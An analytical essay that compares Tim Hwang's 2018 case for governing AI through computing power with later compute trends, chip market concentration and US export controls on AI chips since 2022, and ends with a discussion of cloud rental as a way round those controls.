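# Tim Hwang's 2018 argument for governing AI through computing power, compared with later research and policy

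## What Hwang argued in 2018

Compute governance means using access to computing power, or information about it, to pursue policy aims for artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems run on chips, and a fairly small number of companies design and make the best ones. A government can also count, subsidise or withhold chips far more easily than software. In March 2018, Tim Hwang made an early extended case for this approach in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*.

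Hwang was then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab. He had led Google's global public policy work on AI before becoming director of the Harvard–MIT Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, according to SFMOMA's interview with him, *A Guide to Infrastructures*. His paper appeared more than four years before the US government began restricting exports of AI chips to China. Sastry, Heim and colleagues credited him in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

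### Compute, chips and foundries

Compute means the computing power that goes into AI, both the chips and the number of calculations they perform. Calculations are counted in FLOP; one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, usually written FLOPS (a teraFLOPS is a trillion per second), while the size of a training job is a total, such as 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each running at 100 teraFLOPS (10^14 operations per second), would need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10^25 FLOP.

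Hwang treats the hardware for training and the hardware for inference as separate though overlapping markets. Training produces a model from data or simulated experience, and inference runs the finished model to answer a request. Power consumption and delay matter little when a company trains a vision system in a data centre, but they matter a great deal when the finished system runs in a phone or steers a vehicle.

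An AI chip is any processor suited to this work, and three kinds come up throughout the paper:

- The graphics processor, or GPU, began as a chip for drawing images. It spreads work over many small cores at once, where an ordinary central processor (CPU) has a few powerful ones. Neural networks, the type of model behind the current wave of AI, come down to huge numbers of identical matrix multiplications, which divide neatly among many cores.
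- A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a collection of logic blocks whose connections the customer configures after buying the chip.
- An application-specific integrated circuit, or ASIC, has a design fixed for one purpose. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is the standard example in AI.

FPGAs and ASICs gain speed and save power by giving up flexibility. ASICs are also slow and expensive to develop, so they pay off only in large quantities.

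Some companies, including Intel, Samsung and Texas Instruments, both design and manufacture chips. Others, including Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, only design chips and hire another company, called a foundry, to make them. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Hwang calls the design firms "fabless foundries", a confusing term because they have no factories. The split exists because factories are so expensive. Hwang cites a figure of up to $20 billion for one advanced plant.

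### The argument and its evidence

Hwang does not number his premises, and they are scattered over some forty pages. Put in order, they run like this:

1. Compute is a main input to AI and will stay one.
2. Research, software and expertise spread too widely for a state to control.
3. Hardware is, in his words, "more centralized, more able to be monitored, and less able to evade" governance.
4. Hardware is therefore a usable point of control.

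Hwang begins his case for the importance of compute with the history of neural networks. Researchers had worked out the basics by the 1950s and 1960s, but the technique stayed marginal for decades because computers were too weak. The number of transistors on a chip then rose from 37 million in 2000 to 2.3 billion in 2009, and researchers found that GPUs suited neural networks well. In the ImageNet contest, where teams competed to build software that recognises what is in a picture, no team got its error rate below 25% in 2010 or 2011. AlexNet, the first neural network entered, got below that rate in 2012. Hwang concludes that neural networks could not have reached this level without the computing power, even if researchers had had the right data earlier.

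Having shown that compute was necessary in the past, Hwang argues that it would go on mattering. This part of his premise is a prediction about where research would go, based on three lines of work that were then promising. Two of them, simulation learning and self-play, let a developer buy compute instead of collecting data. In simulation learning, a system practises in a virtual world, so a robot arm can "pick up" far more virtual objects than anyone could store in a warehouse. In self-play, a system learns by competing against itself; DeepMind's AlphaZero reached champion level at Go, chess and shogi without any records of human games. Hwang notes that a simulation has to resemble the real task, and that self-play needs a task in which two agents can usefully compete. The third, meta-learning, automates the design of the learning system, which takes extra compute but may save both data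 and engineers' time.

Hwang argues briefly that knowledge is hard to contain because researchers publish openly, toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch are free, and online courses keep enlarging the pool of people who can use them. He says only that controlling these things will be "challenging over time". Data fits this argument less well. In his conclusion he groups it with software as harder to govern than hardware, but elsewhere he describes it as expensive to collect, sometimes restricted by copyright or privacy law, and a barrier that protects established firms. Something that scarce might itself be a reasonable point of control. His better reason for passing over data is that compute was starting to replace it.

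Hwang's strongest evidence is about market concentration.

| Market | Shares Hwang reports |
|---|---|
| GPUs, third quarter of 2017 | Nvidia 72.8%, AMD the rest |
| FPGAs, 2016 | Xilinx 53%, Altera (part of Intel) 36%, Microsemi 7%, Lattice 3% |
| Contract chip manufacturing, 2016 | TSMC 59%, GlobalFoundries 11%, UMC 9%, SMIC 6% |

Hwang presents TSMC's 59% as a share of "the global market for fabrication", but the industry analysis he cites was limited to pure-play foundries, which only make chips for other companies. It left out Intel and Samsung, so TSMC's share of all chipmaking was well below 59%. The narrower market is arguably the right one for his purposes, because TSMC made much of Nvidia's high-performance line. The Nvidia figure covers GPUs in general, and Hwang gives no separate number for those bought for AI.

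The semiconductor industry is also unevenly spread across countries. US firms made half of the world's semiconductor sales in 2016, but about three-quarters of advanced manufacturing capacity in 2015 was in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and China. The US share of manufacturing capacity had fallen from 42% in 1980 to 16% in 2007. China accounted for 57% of world chip consumption in 2014 but had only around 6% of the most advanced plants in 2015.

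This evidence strongly supports the "more centralized" part of Hwang's claim, but gives less support to "more able to be monitored". Hwang points to a small number of companies with large, fixed factories, which are hard to hide. He does not explain how anyone would track a chip after it left the factory and passed through distributors. His discussion of specialised chips also weakens the case for monitoring. He notes that if a finished model can run on a small device, a malicious user no longer needs a cloud service, where others could more easily spot and stop the activity. The argument is therefore much stronger for chip production and training than for inference.

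The leading chip designers were in California and their main manufacturer was in Taiwan, so neither the US nor the Taiwanese government controlled the whole supply chain. Hwang recognizes this and expects Taiwan's trade and investment policies to become more important to both Washington and Beijing.

### The policy tools, and a warning

Hwang names three kinds of tool in a single paragraph of his conclusion. The first is export controls and trade policy. Export controls require a government licence before listed goods go to listed countries or buyers. Hwang expected them to matter because of where the design firms and factories are.

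Hwang also discusses industrial policy, meaning public support for a domestic chip industry or for reliable access to compute. His model is SEMATECH, a research consortium that US chip companies set up in the 1980s out of fear of Japanese competition. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency contributed $870 million over the years, and the member companies matched it. In 1996, with the US market share growing again, SEMATECH's directors voted to stop taking federal money. Hwang acknowledges a dispute over how much SEMATECH contributed to the recovery, though he reads the consensus as favourable.

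Finally, Hwang lists regulations and industry standards that would favour particular ways of building AI products. He does not elaborate, but an earlier passage suggests he had in mind designs like a photo-sorting model that runs on the phone, so that the pictures never go to a company's servers.

Hwang also describes the review of foreign takeovers at length, though he leaves this tool off his list. In 2017 the US government stopped a Chinese state-backed fund from buying the FPGA maker Lattice, and Congress was considering a bill to widen such reviews.

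He then warns that the advantage hardware offers to policymakers "may not be permanent". Two research areas could reduce the need for compute: one-shot learning, which aims to train a system on very few examples, and transfer learning, which carries knowledge from one domain into another. Worry about access to chips may also lead people to invest in methods that need fewer of them. In that case, a government that relied heavily on controlling chips would help make that control less effective. Hwang doesn't estimate how fast this might happen, and he guesses that effective systems will continue to need a lot of compute.

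### The forecasts

Hwang mixes his predictions in with description, and he hedges most of them. Six are specific enough to check against later events:

- Specialised chips: FPGAs and ASICs will become a natural choice for some uses, especially inference in mass-produced consumer goods, while many developers keep training on GPUs in the near term.
- Location: training will stay in a relatively small number of central facilities, while inference spreads outward onto devices.
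- Data: in fields that suit simulation and self-play, such as robotics, financial markets and military drones, the supply of compute will limit progress more than the supply of data.
- Market structure: the market for AI products will consolidate, with other industries renting AI from a handful of large technology companies.
- Geopolitics: international rivalry over AI will in large part take the form of rivalry over the chip supply chain, above all between the United States and China.
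- Checks before release: because a flaw in a "hard-wired" chip is difficult to repair after sale, companies will come under pressure to test more thoroughly first, and regulators may place more duties on those who create models.

He leaves open whether specialised chips would push the GPU out of first place altogether.

### What was already there in March 2018

The US government had long limited exports of computing power. Its supercomputer controls sorted countries into tiers and required a licence for machines above a set speed. Hwang mentions these rules briefly but does not discuss how poorly they had worked. Congress's auditors at the GAO called the system ineffective in *Export Controls* (2000), because it applied to individual machines and buyers could link many slower, uncontrolled ones. In August 2000 the limit for countries such as China and Russia was 28,000 MTOPS (millions of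 theoretical operations per second), but engineers had already built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS.

The limit then kept rising. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), from the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, raised it to 190,000 MTOPS. The same office's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced that measure with weighted teraFLOPS, which multiplies a machine's speed in high-precision arithmetic by 0.9 for vector processors, a specialised supercomputer design, or by 0.3 for everything else. The new limit of 0.75 therefore equalled 0.75 ÷ 0.3 = 2.5 teraFLOPS for an ordinary machine. Officials chose that level partly because China already had clusters of ordinary parts among the world's 500 fastest computers. By September 2017 the limit had risen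 from 12.5 to 16, according to the trade journal WorldECR (2017). This limit, about 53 teraFLOPS for an ordinary machine, was in force when Hwang wrote.

A limit on finished machines fails when the parts are widely available, and developers who need more compute for training can likewise link many chips. Hwang focuses on who designs and makes the chips, an earlier stage of the supply chain with fewer companies, where linking chips would be less useful as a workaround. He does not draw this contrast himself.

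A second precedent restricted exports to particular buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) added China's National University of Defense Technology and three national supercomputing centres, the sites associated with the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers. Hwang cites a newspaper report that described this as a block on exports. The rule in fact required a licence for every item under US export rules, with applications reviewed case by case, which was milder than the presumption of denial it applied to its other additions. The US government's stated reason was its belief that the supercomputers were being used in nuclear weapons work, and it did not cite concerns about AI.

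The closest precedent for Hwang's idea appeared a month before his paper. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) proposed research into monitoring the inputs to AI, and named computing hardware as the obvious candidate. They compared this to monitoring fissile material under nuclear agreements. They also suggested a public or semi-public database of where the world's computing resources are, which would help if governments later wanted "enforceable limitations on how hardware could be used". Another idea was to build controls into the chips, such as preventing anyone from copying a trained model off a chip without first deleting the original. They raised these ideas in an appendix, as questions for further study. They were wary of export controls because attempts to restrict encryption software that way had gone poorly, and they thought AI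 might be similar enough that such controls should be avoided, or at least used very cautiously.

Hwang cites the report once, in a footnote about "bad actors", and not for what it says about hardware. He did attend the February 2017 Oxford workshop that led to the report. Participants met under Chatham House rules, which bar anyone from attributing remarks to a speaker, so the public record does not show who first raised hardware there. Hwang goes beyond Brundage, Avin and colleagues by comparing hardware with the other inputs and supporting the comparison with market shares and geography.

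### What the paper leaves out

Hwang does not propose a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer would take on legal duties, and he does not measure training runs in total FLOP. The closest figure he gives is a chip speed, the Chinese industry ministry's target of 128 teraFLOPS by 2020. He suggests that regulators might place more duties on the creators of models because hard-wired chips are difficult to repair, not because of the models' size.

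Hwang's account of the supply chain also stops at the foundry. The paper does not discuss lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon and which foundries need to make advanced chips. He comes closest to discussing manufacturing equipment when he notes that many Chinese plants used older or second-hand tools, and when he mentions the blocked Chinese purchase of Aixtron's US business. Aixtron makes equipment for chip factories, though Hwang calls it a semiconductor manufacturer. He also leaves out high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with data. He does observe that limited "external memory bandwidth" had held FPGAs and ASICs back in training, but he treats this as an engineering problem for chip designers and does not discuss who makes the memory.

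## Whether compute stayed central to AI, and where the computing is done

Hwang argued that compute would remain a main input to AI, but he had no measure of how much compute AI systems were using. About eight weeks later, on 16 May 2018, the AI developer OpenAI published *AI and compute*, which reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That was a rise of more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the usual version of Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold rise over the same period.

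### How OpenAI measured compute

OpenAI measured the number of operations used to train a single model, rather than the speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre, because it thought this total was most likely to track how powerful the best models are. The unit was the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for a whole day, or about 10^20 operations. The sample ran from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaZero in late 2017, and included only well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had published enough detail.

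Where a paper described the network fully, OpenAI multiplied the operations for one training example by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. Where it did not, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed and the training time, and then by a guess at how much of that speed the job really used, usually 33% for GPUs. AlexNet's developers had reported five to six days of training on two graphics cards, each rated at 0.00158 petaflop/s:

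2 × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP

Counting AlexNet's operations directly gives 0.0054, which is very close to OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, and an error of that size hardly matters when the total rise is 300,000-fold.

Hwang had described the growth of computing power in transistors per chip. OpenAI gave a compute figure for each model and remarked that compute is "unusually quantifiable", while data and algorithmic progress are hard to track. This helps Hwang's case in a way he had not thought of, since a regulator can write a number into a rule. OpenAI did not draw that conclusion. In May 2018 it called for early work on safety and malicious use, and in a later addendum it advised policymakers to consider more funding for academic research, because some kinds of AI research were becoming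 expensive. It did not propose controlling chips in either text.

### A slower doubling, and a gloomier reading

The 3.4-month doubling did not last. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) covered 121 systems from 1952 to 2022 and found that compute had doubled every 4 to 9 months since deep learning took off, with a central estimate of just under six months. At a six-month doubling time, compute grows by a factor of four in a year, compared with more than 11 at the 3.4-month rate.

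The larger dataset gives a doubling time of 3.7 months over the same years as OpenAI's sample, so OpenAI had not miscounted. But its sample ended just after DeepMind had used exceptional amounts of compute on the game of Go, which made the end of the trend line steeper. AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, remained the largest known training run until August 2021.

Training compute has since grown more slowly than OpenAI's trend, but still very fast. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. In mid-2026 it listed Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a billion times AlexNet's total. Developers publish few of these figures, so a newer model may well have passed it.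 If the 3.4-month doubling had continued, the largest run would have reached roughly 10^31 FLOP by July 2025, when Grok 4 came out.

Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post revised in February 2019, disagreed with the many readers who took the rapid growth in compute as a sign that very capable systems would arrive sooner. He argued that if people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they had also overestimated how much progress each unit of compute produced. They had probably also overestimated how long the growth could last. In other fields, such as drug development, rapidly rising research inputs are usually a cause for pessimism.

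He was partly right about sustainability, since growth in the largest training runs did slow, but his expectation that progress would soon slow too has not held up. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

Garfinkel's point about returns to compute matters for chip controls, though he was not writing about them. If tenfold more compute brings only a modest improvement, a country with a tenth of the compute is only modestly behind. Compute could then be essential to AI and still be a weak way to hold a rival back. Hwang shows that neural networks needed a certain amount of compute to work at all, which is a separate question from how much each further increase improves them.

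### Where training and inference happen

Hwang expected training to stay in a few central facilities, and it has. The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. The largest sites are approaching a gigawatt of power capacity, enough for about a million American homes, and are hard to hide.

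Hwang did mention that training could be scattered through federated learning, in which many separate processors train locally and share their updates to a common model. None of the largest known models were trained on a network of small devices, but developers have started to divide training between large sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters and Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. This is still far from decentralised training, because each run belonged to one company with access to huge facilities. But a rule based only on the number of chips in one building could underestimate the computing power used in such a run.

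Developers may come to rely more on linked clusters for training. Training runs have been getting longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and at that rate the largest will last a full year by around 2029. Epoch AI thinks runs longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions, so developers would then have to build bigger clusters faster or link more of them together.

Hwang's forecast that inference would spread onto devices has failed for leading models, though he allowed that companies would keep offering some models through the cloud. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, including training. The inference half served around a billion users from data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies, and the big cloud companies also offer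 both developers' models to their own customers, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains.

Chips improved on power consumption and delay, the two obstacles Hwang had identified, but the leading models became far larger. Small models run on phones and laptops, so he was right about simpler tasks such as sorting photos. He was wrong about the largest models, but this supports his broader argument, because anyone who wants to misuse the most capable closed models still has to go through a cloud service.

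### GPUs, custom chips and models cast in silicon

Hwang left open whether specialised chips would displace the GPU, and they haven't. In January, the market research firm TrendForce forecast in *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026) that servers with GPUs would make up 69.7% of the year's AI server shipments and servers with ASICs, a type of specialised chip, 27.8%. Three months later, its *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) lowered the forecast ASIC share slightly because of delays to Meta's own chip.

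The January figures leave 2.5% for everything else, including any FPGAs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks only GPUs and custom accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, whose products account for the large majority of AI computing capacity. Hwang gave FPGAs and ASICs almost equal prominence, but FPGAs have turned out to be marginal in this market.

The important ASICs are now data-centre chips that large technology companies design for themselves, rather than the chips for consumer goods that Hwang emphasised. Google holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and its own TPUs supply around three-quarters of that. It has also begun selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. Hwang had seen the beginnings of this shift, noting that the newest TPU at the time could handle training as well as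 inference.

For years, Hwang's concern about flaws in "hard-wired" chips was hypothetical for large language models. In early 2026, a Toronto start-up called Taalas introduced the HC1, a chip with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B built into it. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas co-founder Ljubisa Bajic wrote that the company can turn a new model into hardware in two months, and that the HC1 runs nearly ten times faster than the best alternative while using a tenth of the power. Llama 3.1 8B is small and well behind the leading models. AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas and planned to use the technology alongside its GPUs.

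Taalas introduced the HC1 through a chatbot demonstration and an online service, so the company keeps the chips and can switch them off. Users can also adjust the model slightly by adding extra trained parameters. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) calls the HC1 a test chip. So far, the HC1 does not pose the problem Hwang feared, which would arise if manufacturers put chips like it into cars or toys.

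A similar problem did become common in software. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 8B (the numbers that training produces) for download, which is partly why Taalas chose the model. Once people have copied the weights, the developer cannot recall them or force anyone to install a corrected version. Hwang's argument for more careful testing before release applies just as well here, and in one respect more strongly, because a manufacturer knows how many chips it has sold, but a developer has no such record of how many times its weights have been copied.

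### Whether compute replaced data

Hwang thought simulation, self-play and meta-learning would let developers use compute instead of collecting data. OpenAI's 2018 figures made this look reasonable at the time. The two systems that used the most compute, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, learned by self-play. Neural Architecture Search, an example of meta-learning, ranked not far below them. It trained 12,800 candidate networks on just 50,000 images, compared with AlexNet's 1.2 million, and used about 22 petaflop/s-days of compute, nearly 4,000 times as much as AlexNet.

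The same chart also included a counterexample, Google's neural translation system. OpenAI estimated its training compute at 79 petaflop/s-days, and had to adjust the calculation because the production version had used 100 to 1,000 times more data than the research version. Developers of the leading language models of the next few years also increased data and compute together, training on enormous collections of text from the web, books and computer code. In these systems, compute made much more data useful rather than replacing it, and access to good text became a separate concern.

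Since 2024, AI development has moved back towards Hwang's view. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models have written. Both methods use compute to produce training material. The faster rise in Epoch AI's capability index since September 2024 coincides with this change, although developers changed other things in the same period.

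Hwang's caveat that self-play and simulation suit only certain tasks has held up better than his examples. Reinforcement learning for language models has a similar limit, because it works best where answers are easy to check. Its clearest successes have therefore been in mathematics and programming, neither of which was among the fields he named. Even there, developers usually start with a model already trained on a large amount of human text. Hwang was wrong about how AI developed from 2018 to about 2023, but partly right about what followed.

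Hwang's claim about meta-learning, by which he meant systems that design other systems, is harder to assess. Developers do use a lot of compute to find better designs. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. But much of this was ordinary research by human engineers.

### Who owns the compute

Hwang's forecast of concentration has held up well. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate does not cover every owner, and the underlying data leave out chips smuggled into China.

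Some of the leading developers rent computing power, so figures on who owns it don't fully show who uses it. Epoch AI estimated how much compute the main developers were using in December 2025. Its estimates, below, are given as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same rated capacity.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
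| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Hwang named Google and Facebook as likely winners because they already had a lot of computing power. He did not foresee that two companies with very little hardware of their own would be among the leaders. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, and nearly all of it was rented. Renting has an advantage for governments because a handful of cloud companies hold records of who is renting large amounts of compute.

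His reasoning also differed from what happened. He expected simulation and self-play to erase the advantage that, say, a farm machinery company had in its own data, which would let technology companies enter its market. Cost seems to have been the more direct cause. Training costs for leading models have been rising 3.5-fold a year, while the computing performance that a dollar buys has improved by about 49% a year since 2023. Together, these multiply to about a 5-fold yearly increase, which matches the growth in training compute. Most of that growth has come from higher spending, which few companies can sustain.

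### Better algorithms, and more demand

Hwang warned that new methods might reduce the need for compute. Algorithms have improved quickly. OpenAI researchers estimated in 2020 that a developer could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute than in 2012, which means the compute required had halved about every 16 months. In 2024, researchers including several at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

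Total demand for compute still rose. Halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months reduces it by a factor of about 2.8 a year, but the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing fivefold a year. Developers used the savings to train better models. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and TrendForce expected capital spending by the five largest North American cloud companies to rise 40% in 2026. Training compute has outpaced chip production because the leading developers have taken a growing share of the world's supply. This cannot continue indefinitely, and Epoch AI expects that growth in their training compute could slow once they use most of that supply.

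Hwang thought one-shot learning and transfer learning might save compute, and both research areas made great progress. A large language model can often pick up a task from one or two examples in a request, and it applies knowledge from one subject to another. But developers gave models these abilities by using far more compute in the initial training run.

Hwang's warning still applies to any fixed level of ability. If the computing power needed halves every eight months, a result that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP in two years, and better chips would make it cheaper still. Restricting chips can keep a rival from the most advanced systems while those systems keep getting bigger, but it can only delay when the rival reaches any particular ability. Hwang also suspected that scarcity would push people to find more efficient methods, a possibility that drew wide attention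 once the Chinese developer DeepSeek was working under US export controls.

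## US export controls on AI chips since 2022

Hwang expected rivalry over AI to turn largely into rivalry over the chip supply chain, with Taiwan's foundries at its centre. He wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the US could deny China advanced computing power, and whether China could develop it or acquire it some other way. The US government began trying to deny China this computing power in October 2022.

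### The 2022 limits, and chips designed to fit under them

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The bureau would refuse most applications. It wanted to slow China's military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and its use of AI for surveillance.

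A chip needed a licence only if it passed two limits at once:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, leaving out traffic to ordinary working memory.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

Multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits it works with puts chips of different precision on one scale. A chip scores 4,800 if it performs 300 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, or 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. The limits applied to GPUs, FPGAs and ASICs, so a buyer could not avoid them by switching to a specialised design. The 128-teraFLOPS chip that China's industry ministry had hoped for by 2020 would have scored 2,048, less than half the limit.

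The limit on link speed mattered because large training runs are spread over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The controls covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia only needed to get under one. It slowed the links on its A100, left the processor unchanged and sold the result in China as the A800. It then did the same with the much faster H100.

| Nvidia chip | Speed at 16 bits (teraFLOPS) | Score | Link to other chips (GB/s) |
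|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | about 5,000 | 600 |
| A800 (for China) | 312 | about 5,000 | 400 |
| H100 | about 990 | about 15,800 | 900 |
| H800 (for China) | about 990 | about 15,800 | 400 |
| H20 (for China) | 148 | about 2,370 | 900 |

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security had found that chips outside the limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore dropped the condition on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. A score of 4,800, now called total processing performance, was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls, which ended sales of the A800 and H800.

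The bureau also added a limit on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this limit, a buyer could have linked many small chips, as engineers had once linked ordinary computers to get round the supercomputer controls. A data-centre chip scoring 1,600 or more now needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. Less dense chips fell into a lower tier, which companies could ship to China if they notified the bureau and it did not object within 25 days. The minimum for that tier was a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

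Nvidia responded with the H20. Its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368, and its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9 and put it just outside even the lower tier. Because the link condition was gone, Nvidia could give the H20 full-speed links, and it also gave it faster memory than the original H100 had. Inference, which means running a finished language model, depends heavily on how quickly a chip can read its memory, so the H20 was good for inference, though poor for training.

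A weakness of any published numerical limit is that chip designers can design to it. Exporters had complained that the 2022 calculations could be interpreted in several ways, and the bureau responded with clearer formulas, which also gave designers a more exact target.

### Taiwan, and the machines that make chips

The US foreign direct product rules extend American licensing requirements to goods made abroad with certain American technology or software. TSMC depends on both, so the US could regulate the chips it makes in Taiwan. Washington placed legal duties directly on TSMC, whereas Hwang had expected it to focus on shaping Taiwan's trade and investment policies.

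Those duties did not stop every order. TSMC made more than two million processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside chips) that ended up with the Chinese company Huawei, according to Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Huawei obtained them through intermediaries. In January 2025 the bureau told foundries to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. In November 2026 it narrowed the ways foundries could overcome that presumption.

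The 2022 rules also covered chipmaking equipment, because withholding finished chips would achieve little for long if China could make its own. They restricted supplies to Chinese factories making processors at the 16/14-nanometre generation or better, working memory at 18 nanometres or below, or flash storage with at least 128 layers. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories, even when the goods were not American. The equipment controls took effect the day they were announced, two weeks before those on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security later explained that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines.

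Chipmaking equipment is a narrower point of control than the foundry market Hwang described, and he did not discuss it in detail. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that foundries use for the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has not let it sell any to China. The Netherlands and Japan added controls on some older equipment in 2023. US controls alone would have left Chinese factories with important foreign suppliers.

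China still had many older machines. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC, China's largest foundry, had made without extreme ultraviolet lithography. Hwang had reported that SMIC recruited Liang Mong-song, a former research leader at TSMC, in 2017. Liang became SMIC's co-chief executive and led its work on advanced processes. His move supports Hwang's view that expertise is hard to contain, and shows how expertise can weaken hardware controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the equipment rules again in December 2024 and restricted high-bandwidth memory.

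Hwang also expected industrial policy, and the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided it on a much larger scale than SEMATECH, the research consortium he used as his model. Congress set aside $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, mostly for factories, and about $11 billion for research. TSMC received an award of up to $6.6 billion for its plants in Arizona, where it started producing advanced chips around the end of 2024. The subsidy also works a little like an export control, because companies that take the money must limit their expansion in China for ten years.

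### From presumed refusal to case-by-case review

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted every country into tiers for AI chip licences, and it added a control on the weights of some advanced closed models. Chip companies and several friendly governments objected. In May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

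US policy on chip sales to China changed several times in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, in return for 25%. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same processor, so its performance score is more than six times the H20's and more than three times the 2022 limit.

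The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into regulation in January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and chips of equal or lower performance. The conditions include testing before export, checks on who will use the chips remotely, and a cap on sales to China at half the volume shipped to US customers. The most advanced chips stayed under the old policy.

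These reversals make Hwang's claim harder to judge. He argued that a government could withhold hardware, and the US has shown that it can stop legal sales of a particular chip within days. But he did not consider how long a government would remain willing to block sales when each refusal costs one of its largest companies substantial revenue.

### Renting a chip instead of buying it

A Chinese company that cannot import an H100 chip can rent one in a country such as Malaysia, send its code and data over the internet, and download the finished model. Hwang's argument relies on hardware being physical and hard to move unnoticed, but renting lets the company use the chip without moving it.

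Providing computing capacity through the cloud was also legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in January 2009 that its rules did not cover it, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The gap was nine years old when Hwang wrote, but he did not discuss it.

By October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security knew of reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centres abroad. It responded by requiring licences for chip sales to companies headquartered in China, including their foreign subsidiaries. It only asked cloud companies for comments on renting out access to chips. After the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule left exporters unsure what still applied, the bureau issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that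 the licence requirement still covered those subsidiaries, according to the lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026).

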